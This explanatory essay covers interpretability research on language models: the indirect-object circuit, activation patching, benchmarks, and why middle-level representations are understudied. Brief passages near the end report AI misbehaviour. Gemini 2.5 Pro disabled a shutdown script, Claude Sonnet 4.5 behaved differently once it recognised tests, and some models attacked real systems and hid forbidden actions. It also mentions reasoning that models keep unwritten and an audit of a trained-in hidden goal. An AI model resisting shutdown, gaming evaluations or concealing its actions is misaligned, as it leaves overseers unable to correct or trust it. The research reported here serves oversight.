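# Studying the middle of a language model: between token-level mechanisms and high-level capabilities

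## What a language model computes between its input and its output

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Engineers design the network and its training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody chooses what each number is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Most studies of language models have examined either small mechanisms that explain the choice of a single word or capabilities that anyone can measure from finished answers. Researchers know much less about the computation between these two, which happens after the network has taken in the text and before it produces a word. Some of what the network computes there stays in use over many words.

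### From prompt to next token

Most readers would continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small usually does too. It is a model with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), from a family that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, which is much of its appeal to people who want to study how a model works internally.

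Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example of "preposterous", which might be split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous", and puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Each word in the Mary and John prompt is common enough to be a single token, so the prompt has 14 tokens, including the comma. The network looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a learned table. In GPT-2 small, the list has 768 entries. The network then adds a second list, which encodes the token's position in the text, to the embedding.

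From here on, each of the 14 positions has its own running vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds something to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. A layer has two parts, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

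h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Roughly speaking, attention heads move information between positions and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform it. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the given position. A head "attends to" Mary when its weight on Mary's position is large. An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to 768 numbers. MLPs often supply remembered facts as well.

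After the last layer, only the vector at the final "to" matters for predicting the next token. A matrix called the unembedding turns this vector into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The program picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for each new token.

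Each logit is a sum because the final vector is a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes a token's logit as the sum of contributions from the embedding, each head and each MLP. This decomposition is convenient, but it includes only direct contributions. If a head in layer 3 changes what a head in layer 9 picks up, the effect counts as part of the layer 9 head's contribution.

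### Representations and directions

An activation is an intermediate list of numbers that some part of the network produces for one token position on one input. Machine-learning papers often call any activation a representation, but philosophers use the word more strictly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the pattern inside the system, from its content, what the pattern stands for. Suppose that some pattern in the vector at "to" appears whenever one of the names has occurred twice, and that later layers use it. The pattern is the vehicle and the repetition is the content. On the stricter view, a pattern that nothing downstream uses represents nothing, however reliably it appears with repeated names. It is easier to establish that information is present in an activation than that the model uses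 it. Here, "intermediate representation" means any information that activations encode between the reading of the input and the choice of the next token, whether or not the model uses it.

The usual guess is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. An activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has numbers, and this example uses three instead of 768 to keep the arithmetic short. If the activation is (2, 1, 5) and the direction for "this name is a repeat" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. This sum, called the projection, measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding three times the direction to the activation gives (3.8, 3.4, 5) and raises the projection to 5. If the guess is right, the model should now behave as if the repetition were more pronounced. Directions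 suit the residual stream better than single entries do, because no operation there singles out the separate entries. Rotating the whole coordinate system and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to match would leave the computation unchanged.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions. In its strong form, every activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its strength on that input. In its weak form, only some concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the weak form, since simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations and adding a single direction can change what a model writes. They also list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong form, including concepts spread over several interacting dimensions. Finding a direction that works also doesn't show that it is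 the only one. For example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may not encode refusal only there.

### Explaining one token: the indirect-object circuit

The best-known study at the level of the single token concerns the kind of sentence above. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called the task indirect object identification: of the two names, supply the one that is not the subject of the last clause. They scored the model by its logit difference,

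LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

Subtracting John's logit from Mary's cancels anything that raises both equally, such as the effect of a component that detects only that a name should come next. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John, since e^3.56 ≈ 35. The name in Mary's role had a higher logit than the name in John's role in 99.3% of the prompts.

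That figure slightly overstates the model's ability. The model gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%, and most of the rest went to words that were neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the paper's own prompts. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure whether the model would have produced a name at all. This makes it useful for tracing a mechanism but a poor measure of ability.

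Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs what remains. They traced this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which contribute most to the result. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and attend to the first. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) act at the final "to", where they use the duplicate signal from the second "John" to reduce how much later heads attend to John. Those later heads, called name movers, then attend mostly to Mary and copy that name into the output.

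To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with an average taken over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original. The team considered this the most detailed account of a natural behaviour in a language model up to then, but they also reported gaps in it. Removing all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, previously inactive, supplied the name instead. A deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's, nearly the whole effect. The team also left the MLPs unexplained.

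### Activation patching

The main tool for this kind of work is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the experimenter saves its activations. The corrupted run uses a prompt with a different answer, here "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", which calls for "John". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its saved value from the clean run.

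Some invented numbers make the scoring plain. Let the logit difference, always Mary minus John, be 4 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Suppose that patching one head brings it to 3. Then

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

A recovery of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. The patched activation comes from a run on the clean prompt, so it reflects the computation of all earlier layers in that run. A recovery of 0.8 at one head therefore does not mean that the head contains 80% of the mechanism. Several sites along one chain can each score 0.8, and the scores need not add up to 1.

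The formula can also mislead when a patch simply damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that such damage tends to weaken the model's preference for one name over the other. If it leaves the logits for Mary and John equal, the logit difference is 0 and the formula gives (0 + 1) / 5 = 0.2. The patch then appears to recover a fifth of the effect, even though the patched activation may have contained no information about Mary. Checking the two logits separately reveals the error, because Mary's will not have risen.

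The result can also depend on the direction of copying. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, as above, tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the answer survives without the clean one. If a later component needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring A brings the answer back, but corrupting A has no effect. The spare name movers in GPT-2 small are roughly an example of the second case. In both directions, patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts in the example call for a name, so patching between them cannot locate what makes the model predict a name.

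Patching heads one at a time can also miss heads in the circuit and interactions between heads. When Zhang and Nanda tried it on this same circuit, scoring by logit difference, three of the four S-inhibition heads passed their detection threshold but only one of the three name movers did. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain part of the problem by counting coefficients. They represent the output of each of two connected heads by one number and assume that the logit difference is a polynomial of degree three or less in those numbers. Such a polynomial has 10 coefficients. If the second head's number depends linearly on the first's, patching one head at a time fixes at most 7 independent combinations of the coefficients, which leaves at least 3 of 10, or 30%, undetermined. With five heads, it leaves 40 of 56, or 71%. Patching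 one head at a time therefore can't fully determine how heads interact, meaning whether one head still has the same effect once another has changed.

The remedy is to change both heads. Kadu and colleagues did this with an S-inhibition head and a name mover, and the name mover's effect shifted by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. So for this connection, the single-head measurement still held when both heads were changed. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

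### Measuring a capability

The other familiar kind of study is behavioural research, which Chang and Bergen describe as treating a language model as a black box that takes in text and returns probabilities over text. It typically produces a benchmark score, the share of questions in a fixed set that the model gets right. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports both kinds of result for four small open models. The models were tested on indirect-object prompts and on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with four options each. They saw no worked examples and always output their most probable token.

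| Model | Indirect object | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 82% | 79% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 93% | 79% |

The ARC scores rise with model size, as expected. The scores in the first column do not, and Llama, the largest model, comes last. Llama can probably tell Mary from John, but continued some sentences in another reasonable way that the scoring counted as a miss. GPT-2 small scores 3% on ARC, where random guessing among the four letters would give 25%, so presumably most of its replies were not one of those letters. These scores therefore depend on what a model knows, whether it answers in the expected format, and how it tends to continue text.

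Behavioural work can explain a model's errors from inputs and outputs alone, as well as measure how often they occur. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The number 30 is far more common in ordinary text, so a model trained to predict text could well be biased towards it.

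A language model's behaviour does not determine the mechanism that produces it. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer, meaning that copying those heads' outputs from another prompt makes the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. One run needed a single head and another needed five, although the two models scored almost the same on the task (99% and 97%).

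### Two meanings of "the middle"

The gap between the mechanism for one token and the score for a whole capability can be called the middle, but "middle" can refer to depth or to level of description, and the two don't always coincide. By depth, layers 5 to 8 of GPT-2 small are near the middle of its 12 layers, though researchers have to measure where the middle layers begin and end in each model. The middle level of description is somewhere between single components and overall behaviour.

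The standard reference for the second meaning is the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed three levels for explaining any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers as decimal digits, adds the rightmost digits first and carries. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or a chip. The indirect-object study can be divided the same way. The task is to supply the name that is not the subject. The algorithm is to find the names, drop the repeated one and output the other, and the implementation is a list of attention heads. Marr's algorithmic level is the middle level of description. Williams and colleagues warn against treating any level as the real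 one, because a part at one level usually has its own mechanism at the level below, and the most useful level depends on the purpose.

The four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, counting from zero, a little past the middle of the network. Patching these heads lowers the logit difference. That result belongs entirely to the level of implementation, because it shows where something is but not what it contains. To find out what it contains, Wang and colleagues patched the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads, using outputs from sentences where the first mention of the subject was in a different position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different name in the same position, the figure was under 8%. The earlier heads therefore pass along mainly the position of the first "John", and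 very little about the name itself. This is a claim about representation, which is a higher level of description than implementation, even though it concerns the same layers.

The three-step algorithm is a middle-level explanation, but it spans most of the model's layers, from a duplicate-token head in the first layer to name movers in layers 9 and 10. Some of the evidence for it doesn't involve layers. If the model works by dropping repeated names, then repeating Mary as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John there instead, the share was 0.4%. They conceded that someone patient enough could have found these sentences without knowing anything about the circuit.

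## Why the middle has been studied less than either end

The indirect-object study worked largely because its prompts all have the same layout and a single-token answer that is known in advance. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, argue that interpretability researchers have come to rely on prompts like these, and that most of the capabilities that matter for safety and trust don't fit them. This reliance explains much of the neglect of the middle, but not all of it.

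### What token-aligned prompts make easy

Golechha and Dao call a task token-aligned when its prompts have a predictable structure and the tokens of interest appear in predictable places. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the second "John" is the tenth token and the final "to" is the fourteenth. If an experimenter substitutes other single-token names, places and objects, these positions stay the same.

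Scoring is then easy, because the experimenter only has to compare two logits for the first token the model produces. Averages also become meaningful. The average activation at position 10, over thousands of prompts, is the average for a repeated name, and the indirect-object team relied on such averages to test their circuit. In ordinary text, position 10 might hold "because" in one prompt and half a surname in the next, so the average would mean very little. Experimenters can also switch off a component at a single position, since they know what that position holds in every prompt.

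Pairs of prompts for activation patching are very easy to make when the answer depends on a name. Swapping one name turns the clean prompt into a corrupted prompt of the same length with a different answer, so every activation in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other. It is much less clear how to corrupt a question like "Should I confess?" In their study of dishonesty, Golechha and Dao instead patched activations between runs of the same prompt with and without a steering vector.

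They also repeat the complaint that almost all tasks of this kind are simple enough to solve without deep learning. Their examples are identifying indirect objects, induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text) and judging which number is greater. The complaint is fair about scope, but it doesn't make the findings trivial, since GPT-2 small uses 26 attention heads for one of these tasks, which a short ordinary program could do.

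### Where a first-token score fails

Golechha and Dao give an example in which a user tells a chat model, "I cheated on an exam. Should I confess?" The reply opens with "Yes, you should confess", but then tells the user to confess to having got the answer right through hard work, not to cheating. An experimenter who scored this reply by its first token would compare the logits for "Yes" and "No". If the logit for "Yes" were higher by 3 (an invented figure), "Yes" would be about 20 times as likely as "No", and the reply would count as firmly honest even though it advises the user to lie.

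The opposite mistake is just as easy to imagine. A reply that began "No one will enjoy hearing it, but tell your teacher" would count as dishonest, and one that began "That sounds stressful" would count as neither honest nor dishonest.

The exam case shows that a first-token score can fail, but Golechha and Dao give only that example and no rate, so it is unclear whether such a score usually fails. Their appendix prints eight answers from a model that they had pushed towards dishonesty, and seven of them open with a plain "No", so a first-token score would have done fairly well there. A deeper problem is that, even where the score is right, a mechanism that explains the "No" explains only one token. Something also has to keep the next thirty tokens consistent with it, and a first-token experiment does not test for that.

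Researchers can sometimes force a behaviour into token-aligned form, for example by asking a model to answer "true" or "false" to statements about cities. Golechha and Dao warn that this narrows the range of inputs and may change the behaviour itself, from honesty in general to honesty in one specific context. Some evidence suggests that mechanisms found on narrow prompts generalise poorly. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest essay critical of the field, describes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but those components accounted for less of the model's performance when the task's format changed slightly.

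The last of Golechha and Dao's costs is a matter of counting. If the vocabulary 𝒱 has |𝒱| tokens, then there are |𝒱|^N possible outputs of N tokens. Take a vocabulary of 30,000, which is at the low end for language models, and a reply of 20 tokens, roughly the length of the exam answer:

30,000^20 ≈ 3.5 × 10^89.

For a single token, the logits give a score for every possibility. Nobody can list and score every possible whole answer, because there can be more of them than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

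The obstacle is smaller than this number makes it look. Working out the probability of any one answer takes little compute, because it is the product of 20 next-token probabilities. An experimenter can also sample a hundred answers and have a person or another model grade them, as behavioural researchers routinely do. But a grade on a sample of text is noisy, and unlike a logit it doesn't break down into a sum of contributions from heads and MLPs. The lack of such a breakdown is the main problem, because that breakdown is what made the study of single tokens so productive.

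Golechha and Dao conclude that researchers should study representations instead. They define a behaviour as a yes-or-no function of the whole output, such as whether it is truthful or toxic. If the model represents that behaviour as a direction in its activations, an experimenter can measure one number per token position instead of searching through |𝒱|^N outputs. This would make representations convenient to study, but it doesn't show that every behaviour has a suitable one. Their reason to expect such directions is that the step from the final residual stream to the logits is nearly linear, so even a complicated behaviour has to break down into linear pieces at some layer before it can affect the output predictably. That constrains only the layers near the end, so a model could still represent dishonesty non-linearly for most of its depth.

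### No vocabulary and no answer key

Each input vector and output logit in a language model corresponds to a token that anyone can read, and a grader can score the finished answer. But nothing specifies what an activation means, or what it should contain, in a middle layer such as the sixth layer of GPT-2 small.

Researchers haven't settled what they are looking for. Many use "feature" to mean whatever an activation encodes, but as Golechha and Dao point out, if any function of the input counts as a feature, then everything is one. Restricting the word to functions that people can interpret then requires a definition of "interpret". Cammarata has the same problem in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, when estimating how many neurons have one main role. (A neuron here is one entry in the longer list inside an MLP.) The percentage depends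 on how many weak activations one counts, and on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the exact figure, which is reasonable, but measuring next-token accuracy doesn't require such choices.

The lack of known correct answers was a bigger problem for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction stands for something recognisable. The team tracked progress by how closely the sum matched the original activation for a given number of directions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call this a serious tactical error. A perfect match would have been excellent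 news, but they couldn't interpret an error that fell and stayed above zero. In the first six months they learned little about whether the directions gave an interpretable account of an activation. They learned more once they made predictions that could fail. For instance, they expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data, and this was mostly false.

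Benchmarks probably add to the problem, because they need tasks with right answers. Even MIB includes indirect-object prompts and multiple-choice questions. It is hard to tell how much this steers research, because researchers are drawn to these tasks anyway for being token-aligned.

Experimenters can create their own ground truth for the middle. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and others trained a hidden goal into a model, then asked researchers who did not know the goal to find it. Such a goal shows up in whole answers rather than in any particular token, and the organisers know what it is because they trained it in. The test was imperfect because the researchers had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, and they reached a few of the solutions through clever text search. Still, the experiment suggests that ground truth for the middle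 is hard to obtain but not impossible in principle.

Labour is another obstacle. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 post on tracing circuits in Claude, reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours per fifty words, 3,000 words of a model's reasoning would take 180 hours, even if the difficulty grows only in proportion to length. The post proposed better methods, perhaps with AI assistance, to address this. Cammarata now recommends running such experiments with large numbers of AI agents, so this obstacle may shrink faster than the others.

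### Two communities and one earlier literature

Some researchers have looked at the middle layers. *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), traces focused work on the insides of neural language models back to 2016. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property such as a word's grammatical role, on the networks' activations. Most of those networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Many of the early papers found that lower layers encode local features of the text, and a 2019 study found a progression through the layers that resembled the stages of traditional language-processing software. The first workshop on this work, BlackboxNLP, was held in 2018, and by 2020 the main NLP conference had its own interpretability track.

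These researchers soon found problems with their own tools. Without a proper baseline, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, which suggested that the probes were learning much of the task themselves. Critics also pointed out that a model may not use the information a probe finds in it. Some NLP researchers tested this by intervening on activations as early as 2018, but most did not.

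The mechanistic community started with image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classifier. Vision dominated machine learning at the time. At one leading conference that year, over three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, moved to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the newcomers didn't engage the researchers already working on language models. The newcomers often reinvented older methods, rediscovered older findings, and repeated earlier debates about correlation and causation. Several popular guides for beginners start their reading on language models with work from 2021 or 2022.

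Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, and their history reads a little like a complaint from it, but their evidence of duplicated work is good. It is less clear that the split also explains the neglect of the middle. Two groups that ignore each other will tend to duplicate work, but that doesn't explain why neither studied the middle. If NLP researchers had had a workable way to explain open-ended behaviour causally, they could have used it on their own. The split probably slowed progress somewhat, because many newcomers learned to begin with a circuit for one task and never saw the earlier work on what each layer encodes. The difficulty of scoring long answers and the lack of ground truth affected both communities and explain more of the neglect.

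Researchers have studied middle layers extensively, through both probing and circuit analysis. They have rarely produced an account that follows a representation in use over many tokens, holds for varied prompts, and explains how the model's behaviour depends on that representation. Early probing covered many kinds of ordinary sentences but usually showed only that information was present. The indirect-object study tested causes, but only for one template and one token. In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which finds directions for traits such as honesty or power-seeking and adds them to activations to change what a model writes. This method tests causal effects on whole answers, but Golechha and Dao object that it doesn't reveal how the model works, because it shows that adding a direction makes the answers dishonest and little about what happens in between.

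Complete accounts are rare even by the field's own definitions. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, "mechanistic" in its narrow technical sense requires a causal explanation that runs through intermediate representations, which rules out correlational probing and purely behavioural tests. Some researchers also require an unbroken causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early mechanistic work.

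### Whether such an account is possible

The middle might also have been neglected because it has no tidy structure to find. The AI Frontiers essay argues that mechanistic interpretability is probably intractable. It compares language models to weather systems and brains, which consist of huge numbers of parts with weak, non-linear connections. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. People can't fully explain their own choices either. For example, drivers often can't say why they took one parking space and not the one beside it.

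The essay's sharpest argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, which is less than a kilobyte and so more than a billion times smaller. The essay argues that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller in the first place. Any explanation that short will also leave out the unusual cases, where risks often arise.

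The compression argument works against explaining everything a model does at once, but it is much weaker against explaining one behavior. An account of why a model gave dishonest advice about an exam doesn't have to include the model's knowledge of Portuguese grammar. The weather comparison also supports studying the middle, since forecasters succeed by working with pressure and temperature, which are middle-level quantities. The author agrees, and recommends that researchers start from patterns across many neurons, as in representation engineering (which the author has worked on, and so has some stake in). The essay is therefore an argument against building up from the smallest parts, and in places a decent one for studying the middle. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a general account of honesty could be good science and still fail on the one prompt in ten thousand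 that mattered.

The author also argues from interpretability's track record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". Some of the failures are real. One popular kind of saliency map barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so it can't have been showing what the network had learned. In 2021 researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of BERT, an early language model, but the pattern disappeared when they switched to another dataset.

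But the essay dates from May 2025, and Nanda and colleagues give a later counterexample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's standard tests because it had become better at recognising tests. When an Anthropic team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues mention the possibility, which they think unlikely, that the direction also carried something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it created the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. If the result stands, it is a practical success for work on internal representations, and of the top-down kind that the AI Frontiers author would have predicted.

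Cammarata is much more hopeful, though not in reply to the essay. Networks had seemed hopelessly tangled partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, on its most generous measure. But in Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, about 90% of neuron poles (roughly, the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata credits better tools and more modern models.

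If these figures hold up, they remove one of the sceptics' best pieces of evidence. They don't yet explain anything the model does over a paragraph, because a list of a million labelled neurons doesn't show how the neurons work together. testingthewaters (2026) responds to Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, calling the work careful and interesting but noting that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to laboratories' models with unpublished designs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They picked out neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

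Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and helped to found the field, has ended up between the two camps. Introducing an interview with Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". Nanda and his colleagues think a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main qualitative features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has made progress on the legible part and very little on the tail. This view is consistent with the point about unusual cases but not with the idea that the work has produced nothing, and it seems the most defensible reading of the evidence so far.

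### Two laboratories change course

On 1 December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped aiming to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Its new approach, which it calls pragmatic, is to choose a problem that matters for safety, turn it into a task with a checkable result, and use the simplest method that works. The team says this is giving up in a strictly technical sense. It doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with enough time, and it wants some researchers to keep working on it, but not as the field's main focus.

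This partly helps the study of the middle, because the team now prefers to start from the real behaviour of current models, which rarely fits into one token. The team also holds work on tiny models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that don't carry over to larger ones. But a pragmatic project can end before anyone looks inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found confusion in it over whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. They changed the prompt to state that the shutdown came first. The model then complied every time, so the team had no reason to examine its internals.

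Critics of the new approach worry about this. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an opinion post, argues that once researchers have to beat methods that never look inside the model, the work that survives is whatever beats them, whether or not it produces any understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post asks how Newton or Darwin would have fared if they had needed to forecast the benefits of their theories. The DeepMind team admits that its members disagree about how much room to leave for curiosity. Its best reply is that understanding can be the task. Researchers can predict what an intervention will do before they run it, then check whether they were right. The prediction need not be about a single token, so this procedure could suit the middle well.

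Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's historical aim as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and has taken up new work to "characterize model cognition at different levels of abstraction". Anthropic's summary of its recent research gives examples that fall between mechanisms for single tokens and scores for capabilities: translating Claude's activations into readable text, studying a mental workspace whose contents don't appear in the output, and examining how a model uses concepts of emotion.

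Lindsey's reasons have a lot to do with reasoning that models don't write down. A year earlier, the DeepMind team called reading a model's written reasoning "remarkably convenient and powerful", and the Gemini investigation relied on it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team has also been investigating incidents in which models attacked real people's systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Those investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which neither a finished answer nor a circuit for one word is likely to show.

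The tools for studying the middle do not yet meet the demand for them. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour by language models and explains it by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents with only the transcript.

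## Deciding which layers count as the middle

The layers that seem to process text most abstractly don't always match the central third of a model, which is the easy choice for studying the middle. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examined five models that each have 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. In four of them, the phase that looked most like abstract processing of the text started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, Meta's OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The central third of these models, roughly layers 11 to 21, would miss the start of the phase in the first four, and in OPT more than half of those layers would fall outside the phase.

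The boundaries of the middle have to be measured. Researchers have measured how useful each layer's activations are for other tasks, how many dimensions those activations fill, how similar layers are to one another, and how much skipping or swapping layers damages the model. The resulting ranges overlap a good deal but aren't identical.

### How useful each layer's activations are

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used activations from every layer of several models as summaries of texts in 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones together. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are ordinary language models, BERT, which sees the whole text at once and learns to fill in missing words, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The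 average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

The last layers probably do worse because they specialise in the training objective and lose information that doesn't help with it. Skean and colleagues found some support for this in image models. AIM, which is trained to predict each patch of an image from the patches before it, peaked in the middle, while four models that aren't trained this way improved all the way to their last layer. Skean and colleagues concluded that this training method is the main cause of the pattern. BERT doesn't fit that conclusion very well, since it isn't trained this way and its middle layers still beat its last.

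How useful a layer's representations are for other tasks is a better guide to where the middle starts than to where it ends. When Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy levelled off within the phase described above and stayed high in all later layers. The residual stream carries information forward, so a classifier trained on a late layer can do well using information that the model computed much earlier.

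### Counting dimensions

An activation in these five models has 4,096 entries, but the activations that a layer produces on real text may vary in far fewer independent ways. Effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, puts a number on this. The experimenter collects many activations from one layer and finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, which measures the amount of variation along it. Then

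effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36 / 18 = 2. The activations vary in three directions, but the result is less than 3 because one direction dominates. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single non-zero one would give 1.

Skean and colleagues used a closely related measure called matrix-based entropy. It divides each eigenvalue by the total and takes the entropy of the resulting shares, −Σ p ln p. Here the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.87, and e^0.87 ≈ 2.4. This is higher than 2 because entropy gives more weight to the small eigenvalues.

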